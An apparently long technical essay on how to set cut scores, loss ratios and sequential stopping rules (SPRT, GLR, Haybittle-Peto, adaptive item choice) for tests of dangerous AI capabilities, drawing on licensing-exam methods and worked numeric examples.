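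The method comes from education. In *Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items*, Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden applied a binomial model to pass/fail exams in a statistics course for psychology students to work out how many students the exams misclassified.

The loss ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. If the test is a low-effort first screen and a flag only triggers more testing, a false alarm does little harm and the cut score can be lower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) makes this argument about comparing new models with older ones on standard benchmarks. It says developers may choose to send too many models on for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests.

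### Where the threshold falls on the score scale

The example so far assumes that a model at the threshold solves exactly 50% of the items. In practice, someone has to estimate that figure, and any error in the estimate moves the cut score by the same amount.

If the evaluator has expressed the threshold as an ability on the item response scale, it can find the raw cut score by adding up each item's probability of success at that ability. Thompson's simulation used an ability of −0.5, which gave a raw cut of 63.85 on the 100-item test and 122.5 on the 200-item test. Both are above half marks because the simulated examinees could guess, even though the items' difficulty was centred close to the cut. On a question with four options, someone with an even chance of knowing the answer gets it right about 62.5% of the time. An evaluator that ignored guessing would set the cut too low and raise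 false alarms.

But the policy usually describes the threshold in words, and no formula converts that description into an ability level. Licensing bodies have the same problem with the word "competent". Most use some version of the Angoff method, which *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) describes step by step. A panel of experts agrees on a profile of the minimally qualified candidate, someone just good enough for the credential. Each expert then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each item correctly. The experts discuss the items they disagree on, sometimes look at how real candidates performed, and revise their estimates. The average over all items and experts is the recommended cut score.

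For a hazard test, the panel would picture a model just over the capability threshold and estimate its chance of solving each item. This is harder than judging items for a nursing exam, because nursing panellists have worked with barely competent nurses, while biosecurity experts may never have used a barely dangerous model. Disagreement is normal even in licensing. Fabrey and colleagues suggest that panellists practise on three to ten items until their estimates fall within an acceptable range, such as a spread of 20 or 30 points.

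Examiners can also set the cut score by sorting people into qualified and unqualified using some outside criterion, giving both groups the test, and choosing the score that misclassifies the fewest people. Fabrey and colleagues say that programmes rarely do this, because a good outside criterion seldom exists and is expensive to apply when it does. The method is even harder for AI evaluators to use, because so few models are known to be over a threshold.

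Dangerous-capability tests do have human baselines. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance, especially at PhD level in fields such as virology, as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice working with the model does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that the novice still lacks a necessary skill. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes people well below expert level do not pose significant risk. The baseline also varies with how long the experts had, whether they could look things up and how well the study rewarded effort.

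Expert-level scores can differ widely between tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists reference scores in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a policy template for developers whose models are behind the frontier. Human experts score 79% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, while the average expert scores 38.4% on another test of biology protocols. A developer that used the same cut score for both would be far too lenient on one or far too strict on the other.

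The template also separates two numbers that developers could easily confuse. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the best estimate of what a model would score if it had reached the threshold, which corresponds to t in the formulas. An "early warning threshold" is a lower score, and the developer can be confident that a model below it has not reached the threshold. That corresponds to the cut. METR recommends publishing both, which would let outsiders see how far apart they are. A developer that publishes only its cut leaves them unable to tell how much allowance it has made for error. (The gap may also include a margin for future improvements in the model.)

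### Adding the two uncertainties together

Another panel of experts, or another group of volunteers, would produce a different estimate of t. Fabrey and colleagues therefore distinguish the standard error of a test score from the standard error of the panel's cut. If the errors are independent, they combine as

total standard error = √(score error² + panel error²)

Suppose ten experts recommend values for t with a standard deviation of 16 points. The standard error of their average is 16/√10, or about 5 points. On the 63-item test the score error is 6.3 points, so the combined error is 8.0 points. To keep the miss rate at 5%, averaged over the possible true values of the threshold, the evaluator must lower the cut from 39.6% to 36.8%. The false alarm rate then rises from 5% to about 12%.

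Panel error matters far more when the target is strict. With the same ten experts, a test with a 0.1% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate needs about 430 items instead of 114. If the panel's standard error exceeds about 6.5 points, no number of items is enough, because 3.09 standard errors is then more than the 20-point gap. The cut falls below the safe model's average, and a longer test only makes a false alarm more certain. The evaluator should then spend money on more experts or a better baseline before writing more items.

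None of this allows for a mistake that all the experts share. The Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators may pick the wrong bottleneck, so that a model fails the test but still helps an attacker in a way nobody examined. A hundred experts who overlook the same route to harm will agree closely, and their small standard error will be misleading. The Forum mentions adding a safety margin to expert judgement when direct evidence is limited, but evaluators must also use judgement to decide how large that margin should be.

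Some examiners doubt that there is a true passing score to estimate. NCSBN, the council of American nursing regulators, holds that no passing standard is empirically correct, because two panels with different ideas of minimal competence would set different ones. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101* describes adopting a passing score as essentially adopting a policy. This applies only partly to AI, because an experiment can show whether a model lets a novice carry out a procedure. How many novices must succeed before the help counts as meaningful is still a policy choice, and averaging a panel's answers can hide disagreement about it.

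### How licensing bodies move a pass mark

Fabrey and colleagues say that a licensing board may adjust the cut score its panel recommends as long as it has a clear reason, and that either kind of standard error can provide one. They also expect the board to weigh the risk of passing unqualified candidates against the risk of failing qualified ones.

On a hazard test, a high score is a sign of danger, so lowering the cut score makes a missed hazard less likely. The same caution leads licensing programmes to raise the cut score, because a high score on their exams is a sign of safety. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes these programmes as more willing to fail a qualified candidate than to pass an unqualified one.

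If a board sets its cut score at the average score of a borderline candidate, that candidate is misclassified about half the time. Moving the cut score by one standard error reduces this to 16%, by two to 2.3%, and by three to 0.13%. On a hazard test, lowering the cut score by one standard error would still let through about one in six models at the threshold, so a developer that considers a missed hazard much worse than a false alarm would usually have to lower it further.

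Some bodies keep the cut score unchanged and publish the uncertainty around it. NBRC, the American board that certifies respiratory therapists, does this in *Accuracy of a Testing Result* (2026). Its asthma educator exam has a cut of 105 correct answers, with the lower boundary of measurement error at 92. For the sleep disorders exam, the figures are 97 and 84. Candidates who score between the boundary and the cut still fail, though NBRC suggests that they can try again after only brief study. An AI developer could publish a similar band, and outsiders would then know whether a cleared model scored far below the cut or so close to it that it may have been cleared by chance.

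### When the loss grows with distance

A fixed loss ratio treats every miss as equally bad, whether the model is barely over the threshold or far beyond it. It is more realistic to assume that the loss grows with the model's distance above the threshold. *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* (van der Linden and Mellenbergh, 1977) is the standard treatment of this approach and demonstrates it on a statistics test taken by 167 students. *Decisions Based on Tests* (Mellenbergh and van der Linden, 1978) gives the full derivation.

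In the terms of a hazard test, let T be the model's true score, meaning its average over many equivalent tests, and let d be the true score at the threshold. The losses are:

- if the developer clears the model, b₀(T − d) + a₀
- if the developer flags the model, b₁(d − T) + a₁

The slopes b₀ and b₁ set how fast each loss grows with distance from the threshold, and the constants a₀ and a₁ are costs that come with the decision whatever the distance. Flagging has the lower expected loss when

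(b₀ + b₁)(E(T | x) − d) + (a₀ − a₁) > 0

where E(T | x) is the best estimate of the true score given the observed score x.

If the constants are equal, the slopes don't affect the decision. The developer should flag whenever its best estimate of the true score is above the threshold, even if b₀ is 100 times b₁. The steeper loss from misses doesn't lower the cut because both lines continue through zero, so a loss on one side of the threshold becomes a gain on the other. With b₀ = 100 and b₁ = 1, clearing a model one point over the threshold brings a loss of 100, and clearing one a point under brings a gain of 100. The difference between clearing and flagging is 101 on either side, so neither error weighs more.

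This assumption is convenient for examiners because they don't have to measure the slopes. It is hard to accept for a dangerous capability, since clearing a harmless model brings far less benefit than preventing a catastrophe. Vrijhof and colleagues make a more general criticism that researchers choose linear and similar functions partly because they fit the mathematics of test scores, without knowing whether the functions describe what anybody values.

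The linear model can still represent an asymmetry through the constants a₀ and a₁. If a miss carries a larger fixed loss than a false alarm, a₀ exceeds a₁, and the developer should flag the AI model once the estimated true score exceeds d − (a₀ − a₁)/(b₀ + b₁), which is below the threshold d.

The estimate E(T | x) isn't simply the observed score. Mellenbergh and van der Linden pull it towards the average of all test-takers, by an amount that depends on the test's reliability ρ, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. As a share of the items, the optimal cut with equal constants is

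cut = μ + (d − μ)/ρ

where μ is the average score of all the models. Suppose μ is 35%, d is 50% and ρ is 0.8. The optimal cut is 53.75%, which is above the threshold score, because when most models are weak a high score is partly luck. If fixed costs lower the flagging point by 10 points, d in the formula becomes 40% and the cut falls to 41.25%. A low prior therefore pushes the cut up while a heavy fixed cost of missing pushes it down, and the developer needs to account for both.

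A loss that fits hazards better would be zero for correct decisions and, for wrong ones, grow in proportion to the true score's distance from the threshold. Clearing a dangerous model would carry a loss of 100 for each point over the threshold, and flagging a harmless one would carry a loss of 1 for each point under. If the developer's uncertainty about the true score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, it should set the cut about 9 points below the threshold and flag any model whose estimated true score is above the cut. If the loss for each error were fixed, with the same 100-to-1 ratio, the cut would be nearly 12 points below the threshold. The cut doesn't have to go as low when loss grows with distance, because the dangerous models most likely to be cleared are only slightly over the threshold and do the least harm.

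That conclusion depends on harm growing gradually. If one missing skill is all that prevents an attack, a model that barely supplies it may be nearly as dangerous as a much stronger one. In that case, a fixed loss describes the situation better.

### Combining several tests

Developers rarely rely on one test, so they need a rule for combining results. Suppose an evaluator runs three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of missing a real hazard and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none.

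| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any test flags | 14% | 0.01% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Flag only if all three flag | 0.01% | 14% |

Under the any-flag rule, a safe model passes only if none of the three tests gives a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 86%. A dangerous model passes only if all three tests miss it. If all three tests must flag a model for it to fail, a safe model fails only when all three give false alarms, but a dangerous model passes if any one test misses it. METR's template uses an any-flag rule, since a model counts as under the threshold only if it scores below every listed benchmark. This rule fails more safe models as tests are added. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, 40% of safe models would fail at least one.

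The rule should depend on how the tests relate to the harm. If each test covers a different route to a weapon, success on any route is dangerous and the any-flag rule is correct. If the tests cover successive steps on one route, the attacker needs all of them, and a model that can't do one of the steps is safe with respect to that route. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments of this second kind, in which a developer can show low risk by demonstrating that the model lacks at least one necessary ability. But the chances of a miss add up across the steps. To keep the overall miss rate at 5% over three steps, each test needs a miss rate of about 1.7%.

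If all the tests measure the same ability, adding up the scores is better than combining the verdicts. Suppose a model is flagged when any one of three independent tests flags it. Each test can then have a 10% miss rate and the overall miss rate will be 0.1%, since 0.1³ is 0.001. Keeping overall false alarms at 10% takes about 55 items per test, or 165 altogether, whereas a single pooled test needs 114 for the same error rates. Combining verdicts takes more items because a verdict doesn't record how close the score was to the cut. A model that scores just under the cut on all three tests is cleared each time, though its total would look suspicious.

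Medical licensing examiners have tried a middle option on one set of questions about clinical judgement. They gave critical errors more weight and negative points, so a single one could outweigh several good answers. An evaluator could likewise give extra weight to the step that experts consider the main obstacle for an attacker.

All of these rates assume that the tests fail independently, but tests of the same model rarely do. The model may refuse to answer in all three, or the same weak prompting or broken tool may hold it back each time. Suppose a shared problem makes all three tests miss a dangerous model 4% of the time, and the tests are otherwise independent. Each test on its own still has a 5% miss rate, but the any-flag rule now misses 4% of dangerous models instead of 0.0125%, which is about 320 times as many. Adding a fourth test with the same problem would barely lower the miss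 rate.

Shared flaws can also cause false alarms. If the answers to several benchmarks were in the model's training data, the model may do well on all of them, and three flags would be much weaker evidence than they appear. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between evaluations, so that a hidden assumption in one doesn't decide the result and the evaluator can tell whether a model was just lucky or unlucky. Overlap helps most when the tests cover the same ability with different formats, tools and authors, because they are then less likely to share a flaw.

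## Testing item by item with unequal error rates

A fixed-length test gives every model all of its items, even when the first twenty have made the answer clear. A sequential test scores each item as it comes and stops once the evidence favours one decision strongly enough. The evaluator needs a rule for stopping, because continuing until the result looks safe raises the miss rate. If a developer runs the 63-item test with a cut of 25, reruns it with fresh items when it flags the model, and keeps the second result, the miss rate at the threshold nearly doubles, from 3.8% to 7.5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, also warns that prolonging a test gives a system that falls short another opportunity to pass by chance.

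The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows for this repeated looking. Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s for factory quality control, to decide whether enough of a product met its specification. Eggen (2008), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing*, dates its first use on students to 1969.

### The running tally

The evaluator first picks two levels of ability to tell apart. In the running example these are the safe model, which solves 30% of the items, and the model at the threshold, which solves 50%. After each item, the evaluator works out how much more likely the result was from the model at the threshold than from the safe one. Taking logarithms lets these ratios add up to a running tally, which starts at zero:

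- a success adds ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51
- a failure adds ln(0.5/0.7), or −0.34

The evaluator then compares the tally with two boundaries:

- flag the model if the tally reaches ln((1 − β)/α) or higher
- clear the model if the tally falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) or lower
- otherwise, give another item

With a 5% rate for both errors, the boundaries are at +2.94 and −2.94. Six straight successes bring the tally to 3.07, so the evaluator flags the model. Nine straight failures bring it to −3.03, so the evaluator clears it. Most models give mixed results and take longer. After 40 items, the evaluator flags a model still under test if it has solved 20 or more, clears it if it has solved 12 or fewer, and gives it a 41st item if it has solved 13 to 19.

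The boundaries follow from the target error rates. Every run of answers that ends in a clear is at most β/(1 − α) times as likely from a model at the threshold as from the safe model, because the lower boundary is set at that ratio. The same limit therefore applies to the total probability of these runs. The evaluator clears the safe model with probability 1 − α, so the probability of clearing a model at the threshold is at most β/(1 − α) times 1 − α, which is β. The same reasoning about runs that end in a flag gives the upper boundary. In practice, the tally tends to jump slightly past a boundary instead of landing on it, so the true error rates differ a little from the targets, but the miss rate never exceeds β/(1 − α).

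The main advantage of the SPRT, as stated in *ConSol* (2025), is that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average. This holds if the answers are independent and the test-taker is exactly at one of the two chosen levels. *ConSol* uses the SPRT to decide when a language model has produced enough reasoning paths.

### Making a clear harder to earn than a flag

A developer that is more concerned about misses than false alarms can move each boundary outward by a different amount. The second row of the table uses the stricter targets from the fixed-length test.

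| False alarm rate / miss rate | Flag at | Clear at | Straight successes to flag | Straight failures to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | +2.94 | −2.94 | 6 | 9 |
| 10% / 0.1% | +2.30 | −6.80 | 5 | 21 |

The evaluator now flags a model on evidence of about 10 to 1 but clears it only on evidence of 900 to 1. Even a model that fails every item cannot be cleared before item 21. After 40 items, a model that has solved 12 would be cleared under the equal error rates, but now its testing continues. To be cleared at that point, it can have solved at most 7.

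Wald's calculation assumes that the evaluator stops only at a boundary. In practice, a deadline may cut the test short, or somebody may pay for more items later. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, allows for this by using e-processes, which are running measures of the evidence against a hypothesis. If an evaluator rejects the hypothesis only when the measure reaches 1/α, the chance of ever rejecting it wrongly is at most α, no matter when the test stops. The likelihood ratio in favour of the safe model is an e-process, so an evaluator who clears a model only at 1,000 to 1 keeps the miss rate at or below 0.1% whenever the test stops. This requirement moves the lower boundary from −6.80 to −6.91, and a model still needs 21 straight failures to reach it.

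### Where to put the indifference region

The two chosen levels of ability are the edges of the indifference region. Exams usually centre this region on the pass mark, and Thompson (2011), in *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing*, says that test developers often set the edges by adding and subtracting an arbitrary small constant. Setting the region this way in a hazard test would be a serious mistake.

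Suppose the evaluator centres the region on the threshold, with edges at 40% and 60%. Each success now adds 0.41 to the tally and each failure subtracts 0.41. With targets of 10% for false alarms and 0.1% for misses, the evaluator flags the model once successes outnumber failures by 6 and clears it once failures outnumber successes by 17. A model exactly at the threshold is equally likely to succeed or fail on each item, so its tally reaches the lower boundary first, and the evaluator misses it, in 6 cases out of 23 (26%). The 0.1% target applies only to models that solve 60% or more of the items.

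The driving paper notes that the error guarantees are exact only at the two chosen levels. To ensure that a system below specification rarely passes, both levels have to be more conservative than the acceptable limit. On a hazard test, this means that both levels are below the threshold or, as in the running example, that the upper one is exactly on it. A model above the threshold then passes with a probability lower than β.

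The test takes longer if the evaluator raises the lower edge from 30% to 40%, because each item then separates the two levels less well. With the unequal error targets, a flag then takes at least 11 straight successes instead of 5, and a clear takes at least 38 straight failures instead of 21. Eggen simulated 5,000 students on a bank of 250 mathematics items, with a limit of 25 items per student and target error rates of 5%. Widening the region on each side of the cut from 0.11 to 0.21 units of ability lowered the average length from 23.2 items to 11.4, while correct decisions fell only from 95.8% to 95.2%.

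An overall share of correct decisions doesn't show which models are misclassified, so it can make that trade-off look better than it is. On a hazard test, the evaluator can widen the region only downwards. This puts more of the harmless models inside it, where the design no longer limits false alarms.

### When the items run out

An SPRT always ends eventually, but it has no maximum length, and evaluators have limited budgets. If the budget runs out while the tally is between the boundaries, they usually decide by which side of the midpoint the tally is on. With boundaries at ±2.94, the midpoint is zero, so the evaluator picks whichever level of ability explains the answers better. With boundaries at +2.30 and −6.80, the midpoint is −2.25, so the evaluator would clear a model on evidence of about 9.5 to 1, although reaching the lower boundary requires 900 to 1.

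With a 63-item budget, the midpoint rule clears a model that is still undecided after the last item if it has solved 22 items or fewer. The miss rate at the threshold is then about 1%, ten times the target, so models that use the full budget get an ordinary test instead of the very strict one the developer asked for.

The simplest fix is to flag every undecided model. This keeps the miss rate at its designed level, because a model is still cleared only if it reaches the lower boundary of −6.80, but it produces many more false alarms. With 20 items or fewer, the evaluator would flag every model. With 63 items, the safe model reaches the lower boundary only about 36% of the time, so it would be flagged about 64% of the time. The fixed-length test with the same number of items and a similar miss rate had a lower false-alarm rate, 43% to 54%.

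A less wasteful fix is to set a separate cutoff for models still undecided after the last item, chosen so that early and late misses together stay within the target. With 63 items, the evaluator can clear undecided models that have solved 18 or fewer and still keep the total miss rate under 0.1%. False alarms then fall to a little over half of safe models, which is no better than the fixed-length test, though the evaluator will have stopped early on some models. Sixty-three items are too few to meet these targets, even with a sequential rule.

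A developer that has chosen a loss ratio and a prior could instead use them to settle the undecided cases. With L = 100, the evaluator would clear an undecided model if its tally were below −4.61 with a prior of even odds, or below −2.41 with a 10% prior. On 63 items, these thresholds give the same cuts as the fixed-length calculation, 20 and 23 successes. The midpoint of −2.25 is close to −2.41 only by coincidence, because the midpoint rule does not use the prior.

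Sometimes the evaluator can stop early without adding any risk because the remaining items cannot change the verdict. On the 63-item test with a cut of 25, this happens at the 25th success or the 39th failure. Stochastic curtailment also stops the test when a change of verdict is possible but unlikely. Eggen cites an example in which this saved 20% of the items with no loss of accuracy. On a hazard test, the chance of a changed verdict would have to be much lower to stop and clear the model than to stop and flag it.

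### Tests designed around a limit

In *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2008) measured how badly the midpoint rule can fail. They simulated 10,000 tests at each level of ability, drawing at most 50 items per test from a real bank of 1,136 exam items. The pass mark was an ability of −1.32, and the indifference region ran from −1.57 to −1.07.

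Their null hypothesis is that the examinee has mastered the subject, so a type I error is failing someone who has mastered it. On a hazard test, "mastery" means the model is dangerous, so this error is a missed hazard. Thompson uses the opposite convention, in which a type I error is passing someone who should have failed. On a hazard test, that is a false alarm.

For an examinee at the upper edge of the region, the true miss rate of the truncated SPRT was about 16% whether the nominal rate was 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%. Stricter targets did not lower it because they moved the boundaries so far apart that hardly any examinees reached them in 50 items. At a nominal 0.1%, the average test ran to the full 50 items, so nearly all decisions came from the midpoint rule.

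The researchers then compared this test with three others. They set all three to a true miss rate of 5% at the upper edge.

| Test | Average items at upper edge | Misses at upper edge | False alarms at lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 50.0 | 5.0% | 37% |
| Truncated SPRT, midpoint rule | 44.2 | 16.1% | 17% |
| Truncated SPRT, corrected final cut | 44.2 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Modified Haybittle-Peto test | 24.5 | 5.0% | 41% |

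The modified Haybittle-Peto test halves the length because it doesn't tie itself to two fixed levels of ability. After a minimum of five items, the evaluator finds the ability that best fits the answers so far and compares it with an edge of the region. In the terms of a hazard test, the steps are:

- clear the model if its estimated ability is below the upper edge and the answers are at least 40 times as likely at the estimate as at that edge
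- flag the model if its estimated ability is above a lower reference point and the answers are at least 27 times as likely at the estimate as at that point
- if neither has happened by item 50, clear the model only if its estimate is below the upper edge and the answers are at least 4 times as likely there as at that edge, and otherwise flag it

Bartroff and colleagues found the three multiples by simulation. They assigned half of the 5% miss rate to early stops and half to the final item. If the test ends without a decision, it flags the model by default. This suits a hazard test, although the researchers chose the default to protect competent candidates.

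The budget sets the lower reference point, which is the ability at which a fixed test of 50 items would have a 5% false alarm rate, given a 5% miss rate at the upper edge. Here it was −1.95, well below the −1.57 that the exam's designers had in mind. Fifty items therefore could not separate −1.57 from −1.07 under any stopping rule, which is why every test in the table that keeps misses to 5% has a false alarm rate near 40% at −1.57. The same calculation for the running example, with 63 items and targets of 10% and 0.1%, puts the lower point at a model that solves about 24% of the items. An evaluator who worked this out in advance would know that the budget was too small to reliably clear a model that solves 30% of them.

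The new test saved the most items for examinees far above the pass mark, who on a hazard test would be the plainly dangerous models. At an ability of −0.5, it took 12.6 items on average, compared with 27.6 for the truncated SPRT. At −2.0, where an evaluator would usually clear the model, the averages were 22.1 and 27.8.

The results also confirm the danger of centring the region on the threshold. An examinee exactly at the real pass mark failed 49% of the time under the midpoint rule and 25% under the modified Haybittle-Peto test.

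Anyone who copies formulas from this literature should rederive the boundaries first. The online version of the paper by Bartroff and colleagues seems to swap the two error rates. The paper's simulations are unaffected because they use equal error rates. But an evaluator who entered a 0.1% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate would clear a model at −2.30 and flag it at +6.80. The test would then miss up to 10% of models at the threshold, rather than the intended 0.1%, and would almost never raise a false alarm.

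### The generalized likelihood ratio

Thompson studied a simpler way to use the best-fitting ability, called the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR). It works like the SPRT, but compares the best-fitting ability above the region with the best-fitting ability below it, instead of comparing the two edges. In Thompson's illustration, the answers are 1.25 times as likely at the upper edge as at the lower edge, but 1.41 times as likely at the best-fitting ability, which lies above the region. The same answers therefore count as stronger evidence under the GLR, so the test can stop sooner.

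He tried it on the simulated exam described earlier, with between 20 and 200 items for each examinee:

| Method | Region on each side of the cut | Average items | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 0.2 | 55.8 | 96.2% |
| GLR | 0.2 | 48.4 | 96.1% |
| SPRT | 0.3 | 39.3 | 95.7% |
| GLR | 0.3 | 37.6 | 95.7% |
| Confidence interval | none | 51.7 | 95.7% |

The last method stops when a 95% confidence interval around the estimated ability no longer contains the cut. The GLR needed seven fewer items than the SPRT with the narrow region but only two fewer with the wide one. The difference shrinks because the best fit falls inside a wide region more often, and when it does, the two methods make the same calculation. Thompson concludes that exam programmes should prefer the GLR because it was never less efficient and requires only a small software change.

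That advice needs a caveat for a hazard test with a strict miss rate, because Thompson kept Wald's boundaries, and Bartroff and colleagues point out that Wald's formulas do not apply to generalized ratios. In the running example, the best-fitting success rate after a string of failures is zero, and each failure is twice as likely at that rate as at the threshold. Ten straight failures therefore give odds of 1,024 to 1, enough to pass the 900-to-1 boundary, whereas the SPRT required 21 failures. A model at the threshold fails its first ten items 0.098% of the time. That sequence alone uses up nearly all of the 0.1% allowance for wrongly clearing a model, and many other sequences also lead to a wrong clear. An evaluator who wants the shorter test has to find new boundaries by simulation, as Bartroff and colleagues did.

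### Choosing which items to give

All the items in the running example are equally difficult, so their order doesn't matter. When the items in a bank vary, the evaluator can also choose which one to give next. Thompson (2007) describes two ways to do this in *A Practitioner’s Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing*. The evaluator can pick the items most informative at the cut, or re-estimate the test-taker's ability after each answer and pick the items most informative at that estimate.

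His later paper reports that the SPRT and the GLR work best when items are chosen at the cut, while confidence intervals work best when items are chosen at the current estimate. The drawback of choosing at the cut is that every test-taker gets the same items. Successive AI models would be tested on the same questions, giving those questions more chances to leak into training data.

Choosing items whose difficulty is at the threshold is also inefficient when the model is far below it. For example, two items might both have a discrimination of 1, with one at the threshold in difficulty and the other 1.5 units easier. For the safe model, 0.85 units below the threshold, the two are about equally useful, with the harder item lowering the tally by 0.08 on average and the easier one by 0.07. For a model 3 units below the threshold, the harder item lowers the tally by 0.30 on average and the easier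 one by 0.48. An evaluator who expects a model to be harmless can therefore clear it sooner by using relevant items somewhat below the threshold in difficulty.

The choice of information measure seems to matter less. Fisher information measures how sharply an item's success rate changes at a single ability level, while Kullback-Leibler information measures how well an item separates two ability levels. Eggen compared them on a test with three grades separated by two cutoffs. When the computer first identified the nearer cutoff and then chose items for it, the test took 16.8 items on average with either measure. Choosing items to separate two fixed points took 18.4 to 18.7 items.

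The choice of items can also reflect that one kind of error is worse than the other. Thompson's guide describes a method called minimum expected cost, in which the test's owner states how bad each kind of error is. Before each item, the computer calculates the expected cost of a wrong decision after a success and after a failure on each candidate item, weights the two by their probability, and picks the item with the lowest total. The method needs each item's success rate among test-takers known to belong to each group, which AI evaluators seldom have for dangerous models.

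An evaluator may also want every test to cover certain skills, since a short test could otherwise stop before reaching one of them. Bartroff and colleagues divided their item bank into three topics with fixed shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and gave no item to more than a quarter of examinees. At the upper edge, the average length of the modified Haybittle-Peto test rose from 24.5 items to 29.8, and the miss rate stayed at 5%. The truncated SPRT with the midpoint rule got worse, missing 19% with an average of 47.5 items.

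### Checking the true error rates

The formulas for error rates are unreliable when a test has a maximum length, varied items or a generalized ratio, so evaluators usually simulate the whole procedure instead. The evaluator sets a simulated model's ability at the threshold, uses the response curves to generate a success or failure on each item, and applies the stopping rule. Over many runs, the share that end in a clear is the missed hazard rate. Repeating this with ability set at the lower edge, and counting how often the model is flagged, gives the false alarm rate. The simulation takes little compute because no real model has to answer the items.

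Checking a strict miss rate takes many simulated tests. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the evaluator can expect ten misses in 10,000 tests, give or take about three. With that many tests, the evaluator can detect a miss rate of 1% but can't distinguish 0.10% from 0.13%. Running a million tests reduces the uncertainty from about 0.03 to about 0.003 percentage points.

In Thompson's second simulation, tests designed for 99% accuracy never got above about 96%, and they fell to around 92% with very wide indifference regions. He calls for more research into the cause, but part of it is that the design doesn't guarantee accuracy for examinees inside the indifference region. With the narrow region of 0.2 on each side of the cut, about 14% of his examinees were inside it, and classifying many of them was close to a coin toss. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how many test-takers are near the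 cut. For a hazard test, the number to simulate is the miss rate for a model exactly at the threshold.

Based on the same results, Thompson advises test developers to simulate their own item bank and population to find the width of the region that gives the shortest test at the accuracy they need, rather than guessing the width. An AI evaluator can set the lower edge this way, but the upper edge has to stay at or below the threshold, no matter how many items a higher one would save.

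Simulations miss errors that their assumptions rule out. Most treat answers as independent once ability is fixed, but AI evaluators often break this assumption by running the same item several times or writing close variants of it. In an extreme case, every item comes in a pair that the model either solves twice or fails twice. The tally then counts all the evidence twice, so what looks like 900 to 1 is really 30 to 1. With boundaries at +2.30 and −6.80, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%, but a simulation that generated each answer independently would still give 0.1%. The evaluator should either count each group of related attempts as one item or build the dependence into the simulation.

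### What adaptive tests of language models have aimed at

Researchers applied many of these methods to language models in 2025 and 2026, but mostly to get precise scores with fewer items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated item difficulties from the answers of more than 3,000 models, then gave each new model the items most informative at its current estimated ability. The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. On one benchmark of 5,600 items, 41 were enough to come close to the estimate from the full set. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 38 models a medical exam whose items had already been calibrated on more than 40,000 students. Testing stopped at a standard error of 0.3 and used 1.3% of the 2,815 items,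 and the results correlated almost perfectly with those from the full set.

The UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool, optstop, also aims at precision. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) chooses to stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, rather than when the evidence favours one hypothesis, because evaluators often want to describe how well a model performs. By default, optstop gives a 97% credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with 97% probability. Nine trials each had about 2,000 planned attempts. Stopping once this interval was narrower than 5 percentage points, or was no longer shrinking usefully, would have avoided 57% to 97% of the attempts.

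A precision rule, which ends testing once the estimate is precise enough, can require more attempts than classification needs. If attempts are independent, estimating a 30% success rate to within a 5-point interval takes about 1,600 attempts, whereas the fixed-length test separated 30% from 50% with 114, at a 0.1% miss rate. A precision rule can also stop too soon. If it ends the test at a standard error of 0.3 and the model's estimate is 0.3 below the threshold, there is still about a 16% chance that the model is over the threshold.

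Pilditch does build in one asymmetry that matters for hazards. If a model's measured success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its real width and keeps sampling, since a rare success might not have appeared yet. The nine trials never triggered this safeguard because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, so Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. The safeguard makes the evaluator slower to conclude that a rare ability is absent, but it doesn't set a miss rate for any threshold.

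Other methods decide something other than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) stops testing when it is confident of the order of each pair of neighbouring models in a ranking, and reports a tie if the budget runs out first. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a chosen level, and makes each new attempt on the prompt that should reduce the uncertainty most. This took 43% to 44% fewer attempts on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, but gained little on a set of harmful requests because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way. The method sorts prompts rather than models, and it sets no miss or false alarm rate.

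The nearest to a threshold test is *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which checks whether a model breaks a rule more often than a set limit. It stops as soon as a confidence band around the observed rate lies wholly below the limit or wholly above it. After n attempts, the band extends on either side by

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the chance that the band ever fails to contain the true rate. Because the guarantee covers every n at once, the evaluator can stop at any time. Applied to the running example, with the limit at 50%, a model that keeps solving exactly 30% would earn a clear after 71 items with δ at 5%, or 121 with δ at 0.1%. The evaluator doesn't have to choose an indifference region. But a model exactly at the limit will probably never get a verdict, so the evaluator still needs a rule for when the items run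 out. The paper uses a single δ for both errors, and a hazard test could use a smaller one for clearing than for flagging.

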